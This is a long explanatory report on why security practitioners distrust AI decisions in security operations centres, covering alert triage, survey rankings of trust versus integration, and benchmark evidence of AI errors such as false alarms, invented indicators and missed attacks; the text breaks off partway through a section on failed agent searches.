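# Trust in AI Security Decisions as a Barrier to Adoption

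## AI in security operations and what trusting its decisions involves

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired as a service, that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work starts from alerts, which are notices from monitoring tools that some activity may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and there are too many for people to read carefully, but missing one of the few real attacks can be ruinous. SOCs therefore use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort alerts, help investigate them and sometimes act on them, though staff do not always believe the results. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, practitioners named trust in AI decisions as the main obstacle to integrating AI, ahead of connecting it to existing systems.

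### The path of an alert

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, report on fourteen months inside the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. One alert concerned a Windows computer that had contacted a public website that shows visitors their own IP address. The website is harmless, but a detection rule flags this kind of contact because infostealers, malware that steals data such as passwords, use similar sites to report a victim's address.

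Several kinds of tool use rules of this sort. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors individual computers and compares their activity with descriptions of suspicious behaviour. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from firewalls, servers and applications in one place. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), by ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, describes how a SIEM checks these logs against rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something stands out. *Carbon Filter* (2025), a paper on sorting EDR alerts, reports that a single EDR customer can face tens of millions of alerts a day.

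Triage, the next step, is deciding which alerts to close, which to investigate and in what order. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts review alerts first, tier 2 analysts investigate those that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and search for intruders on their own initiative.

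Much of the work of investigating an alert is clerical. At the university, a typical alert required a chain of lookups, each depending on the result of the last. The analyst checked the outside address against threat-intelligence services, which keep records of known malicious sites, then searched the SIEM to find which internal address had been in contact with it at the time of the alert. Network records linked that address to a device, and a device register linked the device to a person. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small fraction of the time judging whether the activity was an attack. In the case of the Windows computer, the analyst found no activity that matched an infection and closed the alert as benign.

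If the evidence had pointed the other way, the SOC would have moved to response. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, advises organisations to declare an incident when events meet criteria set in advance, and to rank incidents by risk rather than order of arrival. Containment may mean disconnecting the computer from the network, blocking traffic or revoking a user's credentials. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform can carry out these steps by script, using "playbooks" that specify which actions to take for each kind of event.

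### Where AI enters

AI can come into this path in three roles, and each asks for a different kind of trust.

A classifier scores alerts by how likely they are to be attacks, often before anyone has read them. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes one that learns from analysts' past triage and closes alerts it scores as benign. In a working security operations center (SOC), it cut the number of alerts shown to analysts by 61% over six months, with a false negative rate of 1.36% over millions of alerts. A SOC makes one large decision to rely on such a system when it lets the classifier close alerts, because nobody then checks most of the individual verdicts.

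When analysts use an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text, they still make the final decision. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to an LLM over ten months. The analysts used it to make sense of data and gather context, and seldom for high-stakes decisions. CSIRO, the Australian science agency, reports that analysts in the study preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions. Interviews suggest that practitioners limit their use of LLMs deliberately. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, spoke to 25 practitioners at 17 organisations. Most valued LLMs for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so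 some of these judgements are about models that are now well out of date.

The university researchers built an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out several steps, and called it the Companion. Given a ticket (the SOC's record of an alert), it alternates between identifying missing information and querying a system for it until it can draft a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It has read-only access to the SOC's systems. Its verdict on the Windows alert was wrong, and the analyst overruled it. The alert linked to a known infostealer sample as background documentation, but the agent's draft treated the sample as though it were on the computer.

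Other agents can act on their decisions. The software company Elastic, for example, says its triage agent can close alerts it classes as harmless if its confidence score (the probability it assigns to its own judgement) exceeds a threshold the customer sets. The feature is off by default, and Elastic suggests comparing the agent's results with the analysts' own handling of alerts before turning it on. Customers can therefore install an agent and decide separately how much freedom to give it.

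### What a wrong decision costs

A security decision is a judgement with consequences for defence. The common ones fail in different ways.

| Security decision | Cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Close an alert as harmless | A real attack continues with nobody looking |
| Put an alert low in the queue | The intruder gains time before anyone investigates |
| Escalate an alert | Experienced analysts spend hours on harmless activity while other alerts wait |
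| Isolate a computer | Someone cannot work, or a service goes down |
| Revoke access or block an address | Legitimate staff or customers lose access |
| Leave a suspect computer connected | The intruder can reach other systems |

A breach at Capita, a British outsourcing company, provides figures for the last row. *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, reports that a malicious file reached an employee's computer on 22 March 2023 and that a high-priority alert followed within ten minutes. Capita's target for responding was one hour, but it took 58 hours to quarantine the device. By the end of the month, the attacker had taken nearly a terabyte of data, including personal information on 6.6 million people, and had released ransomware on Capita's systems. The Independent reported that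 Capita put the cost of the attack at up to £25m before any fine.

The regulator found that Capita's SOC was understaffed and had been missing its response targets for months. Inside Privacy, a legal news site, adds that Capita is understood to have had one analyst per shift. No one seems to have distrusted the alert. An alert that nobody acts on is therefore poor evidence of distrust by itself, because nobody may have been free to act on it.

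ASD's ACSC warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may misclassify ordinary behaviour as an incident and automatically isolate systems, disrupting the services that run on them.

The two basic errors have names. A false positive is harmless activity judged to be an attack. A missed attack, or false negative, is a real attack judged harmless or not noticed. Results from *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, fill all four cells of the standard table:

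| | Agent flagged it as an attack | Agent judged it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** (475) | 461 correct | 14 missed attacks |
| **Harmless activity** (319) | 85 false positives | 234 correct |

Two measures follow from it.

Precision = real attacks flagged ÷ everything flagged = 461 ÷ (461 + 85) ≈ 84%

Recall = real attacks flagged ÷ all real attacks = 461 ÷ (461 + 14) ≈ 97%

Analysts need to know a system's precision, the share of its flags that are real attacks, to judge how far to believe a flag, while managers need to know its recall, the share of attacks it flags, to judge how many get past. Raising one can lower the other. A system that flags everything has perfect recall, but its precision falls to the share of attacks in the queue. Attacks make up about 60% of the cases in *SIR-Bench*, whereas Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about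 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. If the agent kept its benchmark error rates on a queue like that, its recall would still be 97%, but only about one flagged alert in 2,700 would be an attack. Live alerts may well be easier to dismiss than the benchmark's, so this number is only an illustration, but it shows how an analyst could reasonably disbelieve most of the flags from a system with excellent recall.

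### Connected but unused

Technical integration means connecting AI to an organisation's data, tools, permissions and working procedures. It can succeed even if staff do not act on the AI's conclusions. ASD's ACSC notes that an expensive SOAR platform may "sit unused" if staff are sceptical about automating responses.

When the university's other analysts got access to the agent, it could already retrieve tickets, search the SIEM, and look up devices and their owners, but they ran only three tickets through it in more than four weeks. The agent reported its lookup results as text, which analysts would not accept even though it was correct. One insisted on repeating every query by hand. From 28 May 2026, the researchers had the agent attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. Over the following two months, analysts ran 105 tickets through it.

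Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts adopt output they can quickly verify. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because the baseline is only three tickets and the study covers a handful of volunteers at one site who chose which alerts to bring. Convenience may also explain part of the increase. These analysts always attached screenshots to their own reports, so the new feature saved them work and made the agent's draft fit the SOC's procedures, which is arguably a gain in integration. Trust and integration are distinct obstacles, but a single improvement can address both.

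### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The terms for this problem predate LLMs by decades and come from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation so much that its failures go unnoticed, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. They observed that false alarms, a problem familiar to SOC analysts, commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity did not consider how rare the real event is.

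In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as central to explaining why people rely on automation too much or too little. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. This section uses four terms adapted slightly from their account.

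Trust is a person's belief that an AI system will decide correctly. Lee and See define it more strictly, as an attitude that rests on beliefs. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually decides on a given task and under given conditions. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or rejects the output. Calibrated reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance (roughly, misuse) means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance (roughly, disuse) means rejecting right output.

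Trust influences whether people rely on a system, but does not determine it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a system and still not use it, because they lack the time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Conversely, an analyst with a long queue may accept a verdict that she half doubts. *Trust Us*, a paper that tries to reconcile competing definitions of trust in AI, proposes that people weigh their trust against the perceived risk before deciding whether to rely on it. On that model, an analyst could let an agent summarise an alert but refuse to let it disconnect a hospital's server, even if her confidence in the agent had not changed.

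Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the automation can do. Calibrated reliance requires more than calibrated trust. Suppose an agent is right about nine alerts in ten and an analyst believes exactly that. Her trust is calibrated, but if she accepts all ten verdicts, she accepts a wrong one, and if she investigates all ten alerts from scratch, the agent saves her no work. To do better, she needs some sign of which verdict is wrong, and knowing the agent's average accuracy does not provide one.

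People can also trust one function of a system and not another, which Lee and See call functional specificity. The university's analysts similarly relied on some of the agent's functions more than others. Across 108 tickets, they kept some or all of its written draft in 91%, agreed with its verdict in 67% and kept its recommended action in 69%. Outright contradiction was rare. In 29 of the 36 tickets where the verdicts differed, either the agent or the analyst had settled on "uncertain", and often the analyst knew something that no connected system recorded, such as that students routinely set up the kind of network tunnel that had triggered the alert. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the percentages measure how much analysts relied on the agent, not how often they were right to do so.

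## Surveys that rank trust above technical integration

The idea that trust is now a larger obstacle than technical integration rests mainly on one survey. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) surveyed 536 IT and security practitioners worldwide, as well as 57 senior security leaders, who answered a separate questionnaire. Among the difficulties of integrating AI, 40% of the practitioners named transparency and trust in AI decisions, 38% named judging whether vendors' products work, and 34% named hallucination (confident but false output). These shares total more than 100%, so respondents could evidently name more than one difficulty.

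Bromiley writes that in 2025 the hardest part of adopting AI was integrating it into existing systems. He thinks that work has since become easier but trusting the output has not, and he does not expect a quick fix. Practitioners who cannot tell why a system reached a conclusion must either accept it on faith or review it by hand, and the review uses up the time that AI was supposed to save. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* that trust had replaced integration as the top barrier.

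This account's 2026 ranking of trust above technical integration as a barrier to adoption is fairly well supported, with some qualifications. Its claim that the two barriers have changed places has little published support.

### What SANS found in 2024

SANS had asked about the same obstacles two years earlier. *SANS 2024 AI Survey* (Edmonson and Bromiley, 2024), conducted in March and April of that year, asked people who already used AI to select all their "primary challenges while integrating AI into your cybersecurity strategies". A skills gap came first, at 44.1%. Difficulty trusting AI decisions and difficulty integrating AI with existing systems tied for second, at 41.8% each. Judging vendors' products, legal and ethical questions, and finding good training data each drew between 39% and 41%. Cost was the only challenge well below the others, at 31%.

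The summary page for the SANS Institute's *SANS 2024 AI Survey* (2024) lists trust and integration at 42% each, but the page's question-and-answer section mentions only integration as close behind skills. The percentages fit a base of 170 people, which would put the skills gap ahead by only four, 75 to 71. With a gap that small, the ranking means very little, and a writer can easily cite whichever runner-up supports their argument.

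Trust stood at 42% in 2024 and 40% in 2026. With samples of these sizes, chance alone could produce a difference of eight points, so there is no sign that practitioners have become more likely to name it. That is a little surprising, because the share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 39% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 63% in 2026.

If trust now ranks first, it is because other obstacles have dropped below it. Bromiley gives no 2026 figure for integration or for practitioners' view of the skills gap. If hallucination really was third, at 34%, both must have been at or below that level, so integration would have fallen at least eight points since 2024. Chance alone could explain a fall of about eight points, since one of the samples has only 170 people, but a larger fall would support Bromiley's view that the technical work has become easier.

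| Obstacle | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting AI decisions | 42% | Not in SANS's summary | 40% |
| Integrating AI with existing systems | 42% | 60%, for application security only | Not printed |
| Skills gap | 44% | Not in SANS's summary | Not printed for practitioners |
| Judging vendors' products | About 40% | Not in SANS's summary | 38% |
| Hallucination | Not an option | Not in SANS's summary | 34% |

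The answer options also changed. The 2024 list did not include hallucination, and its trust option covered only "Difficulty understanding and trusting AI decisions due to lack of transparency". An analyst who understood how a tool reached its verdicts, but distrusted it because they were often wrong, had no obvious option to choose in 2024 and could have chosen hallucination in 2026. The 2026 report does not reproduce the question, and Bromiley calls the leading item "transparency in AI decisions" in one place and "transparency and trust in AI decisions" in another.

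These details affect the ranking because the three top-ranked answers in 2026 all arguably involve trust. Bromiley treats opaque decisions and doubtful vendor products as parts of one trust problem. If he is right, SANS split distrust across several answer options, and the 40% understates how many practitioners have some form of it. The 40% may also include people who object only that they cannot see the reasoning.

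### Where the 2025 claim comes from

Bromiley gives figures for both years in most of his comparisons with 2025, such as the rise in adoption from 50% to 78%. He gives no figures to support his claim that integration was the hardest part in 2025.

The summary page for the SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 AI Survey* (2025) lists twelve findings, none of which ranks the obstacles to integrating AI in general. But it cites "integration challenges", false positives and unresolved governance as reasons for the slow uptake of more ambitious uses, such as investigating incidents. The SANS Institute's one-page sheet of key findings from the same survey has eight headings, including one about false positives but none about integration.

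A prominent 2025 figure on integration concerns application security specifically, which is the work of finding and fixing flaws in software, often while developers are still writing it. According to Black Duck's page on the *SANS 2025 AI Survey*, 60% of respondents had trouble integrating AI tools with their existing application security methods, and 51% complained of complexity and the resources required. Black Duck sells application security tools and commissioned SANS to study the subject. Tripwire, another security company, also connects the 60% with application security in its review of the survey.

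Only 37% of organisations were using AI for application security in 2025, so 60% of them is about 22% of everyone surveyed. Their integration problem also differed from a SOC's, because a code scanner has to fit into the pipeline developers use to build and release software, whereas a triage agent has to read logs, tickets and device records. Unless SANS has a general ranking for 2025 that it left out of these summaries, the claim that integration was the hardest part overgeneralises from a finding about application security to the whole field.

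At least one other comparison in the 2026 report does not match SANS's earlier figures. Bromiley writes that 71% of practitioners in 2025 expected AI to complement tools such as the SIEM, but the figure in SANS's own summary from that year is 75%. The difference is small, and the two percentages might be based on different groups of respondents, but it is another reason to want the numbers behind the claim about integration.

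Application security at least allows a nearly like-for-like comparison. In 2026 the leading difficulties were complexity and resource demands (44%), ethical and legal concerns (42%), the reliability of the models (42%) and a lack of in-house expertise (41%). Integration was not among them. If it was still an option, the share citing it must have fallen from 60% to roughly 41% or less in a year, which fits Bromiley's account. Trust did not take its place, however, as complaints about reliability also fell, from nearly 50% to 42%. The respondents had also changed, because the share of practitioners using AI in application security had risen from 37% to 67%, and the newcomers may have bought products that were easier to connect.

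Other survey answers suggest that integration is still a problem. When SANS asked practitioners in 2026 what most needed improvement, the top choice was agents that adapt to threats in real time, at 51%. Better integration of AI into security platforms and fewer false positives tied for second, at 43% each. In 2024, more transparent decisions tied for first on the equivalent list, at 61%. Bromiley does not mention transparency among the top requests for 2026, which is odd if opaque decisions have become the main obstacle. Elastic's page on the *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, a separate survey, summarizes one result as adoption having "outrun integration".

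### How much a two-point lead is worth

A margin of error measures how far a percentage might stray from the truth by luck alone, assuming a random sample. For a share p among n people, the usual 95% margin is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In the SANS survey, 40% of respondents named trust. If all 536 practitioners answered the question, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 44%. The 38% who named vendors' products falls well inside that range. If SANS asked only AI users, as it did in 2024, the sample drops to about 418 and the margin grows to nearly five points.

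Respondents could name both obstacles, so a better test of the lead counts only those who named exactly one, since the others don't affect the gap. If naming one had no bearing on naming the other, about 133 people would have named trust but not vendors' products, and about 122 the reverse, a lead of 11. Had those 255 people each chosen by coin toss, a gap of up to 31 would have been unremarkable. People who worry about one obstacle probably tend to worry about the other, which would reduce the noise. But for a lead of 11 to be statistically significant, the overlap would have to be almost complete, with no more than about 30 people naming only one of the two.

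The same calculation gives trust a lead of 32 people over hallucination, which is slightly more than chance would explain, though the lead would be slightly too small to rule out chance if only the AI users answered. If integration ranked below hallucination, it trails trust by at least as much. So more practitioners probably name trust than integration, although the SANS results are not enough to establish that trust is the top obstacle.

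### Who is in the sample

The formula covers only error due to chance, not error from surveying an unrepresentative group. SANS does not describe choosing its respondents at random, and people who follow a training organisation's surveys may well differ from those who do not.

The survey also included only practitioners who confirmed that their organisations were implementing AI or planned to, 536 in all. It excluded anyone whose employer had considered AI and rejected it, perhaps because nobody trusted it. The 2024 question went only to people already using AI in security. Both surveys therefore measure the difficulties of adopters, which are not quite the same as what stops others from adopting.

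Distrust has plainly not stopped those adopters, given that the share using AI in their security strategy rose by 28 points in a year. But it may have kept AI in a minor role. In 2026 only 27% described their deployment as mature, while 33% called it early production, meaning "deployed but not essential", and 21% were still experimenting. Distrust could explain that pattern, but so could the newness of the tools. Bromiley does not provide a breakdown of obstacles by maturity of deployment, which would help to separate the two explanations.

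Differences in who answers a survey and exactly what they are asked can easily outweigh a four-point margin. SANS found that 78% of organisations use AI in their security strategy. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports research by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint in which only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI. A survey by Tines, which sells software for automating security work, found that 99% of SOCs use AI "in some capacity". All three figures date from 2026, and the spread between them is too wide for sampling error to explain.

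### Who paid for the surveys

Fourteen companies sponsored the 2026 SANS survey, including Microsoft, Google, Fortinet, Wiz, Datadog and Arctic Wolf, according to a press release from the SANS Institute (2026). Many of the fourteen sell AI security products or products for securing AI. Google Cloud sponsored the 2024 survey, and Elastic's page on the *SANS 2025 AI Survey* names Elastic as a co-sponsor. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI agents that investigate alerts. Foster Nethercott designed the questions, so Bromiley's employment, if it had any influence, would be more likely to affect the interpretation than the answers.

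The press release calls the 2026 survey the "second annual edition" and quotes Bromiley as saying that SANS has been asking these questions for two years. Both statements leave out the 2024 survey, which he helped write up and which is the one that undercuts the idea that trust is a new obstacle.

It is hard to predict how these interests would affect a result. A company that sells AI to SOCs has no obvious reason to advertise that customers distrust AI, unless it can present its own product as the trustworthy one. SANS sells training, so it stands to gain from the report's recommendation to invest more in the skills of security staff, though the recommendation may be sound.

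Sponsors can shape a survey's message by choosing the questions and the headline, without changing any answers. Strike48, which sells AI agents, surveyed 100 security leaders for a report subtitled *Breaking Through the Trust Barrier*. In the survey, 84% said AI agents should do first-level SOC work, but only 22% were ready to automate that work fully. Strike48 presents the 62-point gap as a matter of trust. Some of those leaders may instead have lacked the budget, data connections, or regulatory permission, and some may want agents to do the work with a human still involved.

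### Leaders, practitioners and analysts

The 57 leaders SANS surveyed ranked their concerns differently from the practitioners. Their top concerns were the efficacy of vendors' products and vendors' responsibility for data (42% each), followed by transparency and the skills gap (33% each). Bromiley concludes that leaders focus on their suppliers, while practitioners worry about the tools they use.

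The samples are too small to support much of that. The 33% of leaders is 19 of 57 people, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so the difference from the practitioners' 40% may be chance. The two groups are closer still on vendors' products, at 42% and 38%. Leaders also had an option about data responsibility that is not among the practitioners' top answers, so the two groups may have been given different lists.

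SANS's comparison is more reliable for a question it asked both groups in identical words. Half of the leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley calls this a real difference in perception. The gap is barely large enough to support that reading, since chance could produce a gap of nearly 14 points between groups of these sizes. Part of the gap may also come from what people understand by "formal", since some leaders reported both a formal programme and a policy still in its early stages.

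A survey of 1,000 cybersecurity professionals, which Sapio Research conducted for the security operations software vendor Exabeam (2025), found much larger differences. Help Net Security's *One in three security teams trust AI to act autonomously* reports that 38% of executives were willing to let AI act independently, compared with only 10% of analysts. Among executives, 71% believed that AI had significantly improved productivity, compared with 22% of analysts. IT Pro's *Executives think AI can supercharge cybersecurity teams* dates the fieldwork to February and March 2025 and quotes an analyst who said of AI that "we just don't trust it to work reliably without us watching it".

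A 28-point gap on independent action would be too large to attribute to chance even if each group had only 50 people. But the question is about autonomy, and an analyst who refuses to let AI act alone may still use it all day. Exabeam also has a product to sell. Its chief AI and product officer acknowledged that analysts were stuck with tools that needed constant supervision, and offered agentic AI as the remedy. Still, the result is unflattering to the industry, which makes it somewhat easier to believe.

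If analysts and executives differ this much, the mix of jobs in a sample could change the result more than a year of technical progress would. The largest role among SANS's "practitioners" is security manager or director, at only 14%. SOC analysts, who deal most directly with AI verdicts on alerts, make up 10%, or about 54 people. Bromiley does not report the analysts' answers separately, and the 40% mostly reflects the opinions of people in other security jobs.

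### Surveys that offer other obstacles

Tines' *Voice of Security 2026* (2026) has a larger sample of 1,813 people at organisations with at least 250 employees, split evenly between leaders and practitioners. Sapio Research conducted the survey, which has a stated margin of error of 2.3 points. When asked for the "main barriers to effective automation in your environment", 35% of respondents named security or compliance concerns, 32% budget or resources, 31% gaps in integration between tools, 30% outdated systems and 29% insufficient skills or training.

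Distrust of AI decisions does not appear among the five. Some respondents who feel it may have chosen "security or compliance concerns", which could cover a manager's fear that an automated action will take down a service, but also a worry about customer data leaking into a chatbot. Tines interprets the result as a governance problem. The question is about automation as a whole, much of which follows fixed scripts and involves no AI, so respondents would not think first of trust in AI decisions.

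Tines also splits technical difficulties into two options, integration gaps and outdated systems. Someone who struggles to connect a new product to a fifteen-year-old database might choose either or both. A single combined option could well have come first. Tines sells a platform for connecting tools, and 92% of its respondents rated "an intelligent workflow platform" as extremely or very valuable. Both results suit its business, but the integration figure is in line with what others find.

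The most direct comparison of trust and integration comes from a survey by Fastly, which sells web application security among other services. People using AI in application security could select several reasons for hesitation. Integration complexity came first, at 46%, followed by internal skills gaps (38%), lack of trust in results (36%), regulatory or compliance concerns (33%) and poor explanation of security findings (23%).

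Fastly also separates distrust of results from complaints about poor explanations, which SANS combined in 2024. More Fastly respondents cited distrust, which suggests that a fuller explanation would not be enough for some of them. Figures from Darktrace, an AI security company, also raise doubts about whether better explanations would be enough. In an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 89% of security professionals say they have good visibility into the reasoning behind AI output, yet 74% are limiting AI's freedom to act until explainability improves. Many people must belong to both groups. Either they consider good visibility insufficient, or they cite "explainability" because it sounds more respectable than a general unease.

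The way a survey asks about a barrier greatly affects how many respondents report it. CIO Influence reports on a survey sponsored by MixMode, which sells AI for detecting threats, in which 70% of organisations found it difficult to integrate AI with legacy systems. That is more than double the share who named integration gaps to Tines, most likely because agreeing that something is difficult commits a respondent to less than choosing it as a main barrier. Likewise, the many surveys that ask only about trust cannot show that it outranks other barriers. SecurityInfoWatch, in *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates*, describes a survey of 1,350 decision-makers in which many organisations remained reluctant to trust AI with autonomous decisions, although 94% used LLMs. Arctic Wolf, a security company that was also one of SANS's sponsors in 2026, commissioned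 the survey. It is good evidence that distrust is common among organisations that use AI, but it does not show how distrust compares with the difficulty of integrating the tools.

### An older complaint

Security teams distrusted automation before LLMs. ThreatQuotient, which sells a platform for managing threat intelligence, has surveyed senior security professionals in Britain, the United States and Australia every year since 2021. The surveys cover automated security processes in general, and only the later ones discuss AI at length.

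| Year | What ThreatQuotient reported |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 59% had confidence in the outcomes of automation |
| 2022 | 84% had at least some trust in them |
| 2023 | Lack of trust in outcomes was the top problem, at 31% |
| 2024 | Lack of trust fell to 20%, and technology, budget and time led |
| 2025 | Lack of trust was back in the top three, with technology and time |

The figures for the first two years come from ThreatQuotient (2022) and measure confidence, while the later ones count people who named distrust as a problem, so the two sets are not directly comparable. In 2023, slow adoption by users and bad decisions ranked just behind distrust. ThreatQuotient (2023) gives blocking harmless domain names and emails as an example of bad decisions, so at least some of the distrust probably came from experience.

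The drop from 31% to 20% is too large to be sampling error if the 2024 sample was about as large as the previous year's 750 people. ThreatQuotient's *The Evolution of Cybersecurity Automation Adoption* (2024) attributes the drop to maturity. It argues that organisations start with high expectations, run into difficulties, and end up using automation for the tasks where it works, by which time they have reason to trust it. ThreatQuotient predicted that AI would go through the same cycle, including the problems with trust. If so, SANS's 2026 survey, taken after a year of very fast adoption, would have reached many teams in the disappointing middle stage.

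The following year's survey, ThreatQuotient's *Cybersecurity Teams Harness Automation and AI To Drive Productivity Gains* (2025), complicates the theory. Distrust was again among the top three obstacles, even though 97% of respondents now considered automation essential. This may be because the automation had changed. ThreatQuotient describes it as increasingly powered by AI, and people who had learned to trust scripts may have had to learn to trust AI models. The answers may also be unstable. The share of British respondents who called automation important rose from 61% to 78% between 2023 and 2024, and it seems unlikely that its actual importance changed that much in a year.

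## How AI security decisions go wrong

Practitioners have good reasons to distrust AI security decisions. Attacks are rare, so even if an AI seldom errs, most of its alerts can be false. Tests from 2025 and 2026 also show several more specific ways the tools fail.

### Rare attacks and wrong flags

Suppose a team receives 4,000 alerts a day, of which 20 come from attacks. Its AI has 95% recall, so it flags 19 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 3,980 harmless alerts, or about 80. Only 19 of the roughly 99 flags are attacks, so the precision is 19%. The AI judges 98% of alerts correctly, but about four in five of the flags an analyst opens will be false alarms.

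The numbers are illustrative, and no daily volume is really typical. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the economics of LLMs in SOCs, cites reports ranging from a few hundred alerts a day to well over ten thousand. What drives the result is the base rate, the share of alerts that come from attacks. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of harmless alerts that the AI wrongly flags, then:

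Precision = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is only 0.5%, so precision depends far more on f than on r. Perfect recall would raise precision from 19% to just 20%. For half the flags to be attacks, f would have to fall from 2% to below 0.5%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson used Bayes' theorem to show that when intrusions are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it seldom flags harmless activity. His example was a small installation that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. If the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

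Axelsson thought that most operators stop trusting a device once half its alarms are false. He based this on studies of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had tested it with intrusion detection. The tolerable share surely depends on how long each false alarm takes to dismiss, and on how much work operators would have without the device. A team that would otherwise read 4,000 alerts may be glad to read 99, even if 80 of them are harmless.

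The answer also depends on what counts as an attack. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts that the SOC of an American supercomputing centre received between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a successful attack, but at least 27% came from failed attempts. With a base rate of 0.01%, one in 210 of the illustrative AI's flags would be correct. If failed attempts counted as attacks, its precision would be about 95%. A precision figure therefore means little unless its author defines an attack.

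Test results can mislead in the same way, because researchers often test with about as many attacks as harmless alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, caught all 50 attacks and cleared 46 of the 50 harmless alerts, a precision of 93%. GPT-5 did better. Amazon's agent in *SIR-Bench* wrongly flagged 27% of harmless cases. The table applies these error rates to the queue of 4,000.

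| Error rates | Flags a day | Attacks among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative AI | 99 | 19 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the balanced test | 338 | 20 | 6% |
| Amazon's agent in *SIR-Bench* | 1,080 | 19 | 2% |

Low precision affects human analysts as well as AI, because the same arithmetic applies to both. Amazon estimates that tier 2 analysts catch 85–90% of attacks and clear 70–80% of harmless alerts, which would give them a precision of about 2% on this queue. Both the analysts and the agent would do better than this in practice, because the harmless cases in Amazon's test were designed to resemble attacks and tier 2 analysts mostly see alerts that someone has already found suspicious.

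### Invented facts and omitted ones

A false statement in an incident report can send a team to the wrong computer. The reported rate of such statements by LLMs depends heavily on what researchers count. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites a system that links its statements to evidence and had a hallucination rate of 0.1% over 1,000 alerts. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models hallucinated in about 66% and 76% of cases. But the models were solving hacking puzzles rather than doing SOC work, and the testers also counted misleading and unjustified statements.

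LLMs sometimes invent details outright. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) examines LLMs that write rules for detecting network attacks. Some rules contained IP addresses that did not exist or the reference numbers of unrelated vulnerabilities. These errors were negligible when the model worked only from descriptions of vulnerabilities, but increased quickly when the researchers added sample attack code, which gave the model more details to confuse.

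*LEGION* (2026) tests how well agents search company logs for traces of an attack. Leading models reported 91–96% of the findings they should have, but only 61–72% of the indicators they listed (specific details that identify an attack, such as an address or a file) were right. Although some of the others may have been real but unrelated to the attack, a team that blocked everything on such a list would still have blocked a good deal that was harmless.

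Omissions are harder to notice because a report doesn't show what it leaves out. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven LLMs on investigating reconstructions of sophisticated attacks. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could reveal, but the evidence they cited supported only 25.0%.

An agent can also reach the right verdict without finding out what the intruder did. Amazon's agent had high recall but found only 41.9% of the further facts that experts expected from an investigation. For malicious files, it found only 18.0%, because it could read the cloud account's logs but not logs of what ran inside each machine.

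Some omissions occur because evidence never reaches the model. In one case in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), a search returned only the top ten values in each field, so the LLM never received the eleventh address that the attackers were using to control infected machines. In another case, tripling the amount of text that could reach the model raised recall from 27% to 98%. Such faults are easy to fix once someone notices them.

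### Empty searches

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested five common LLM agent designs on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Each agent could search a SIEM before closing or escalating an alert. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

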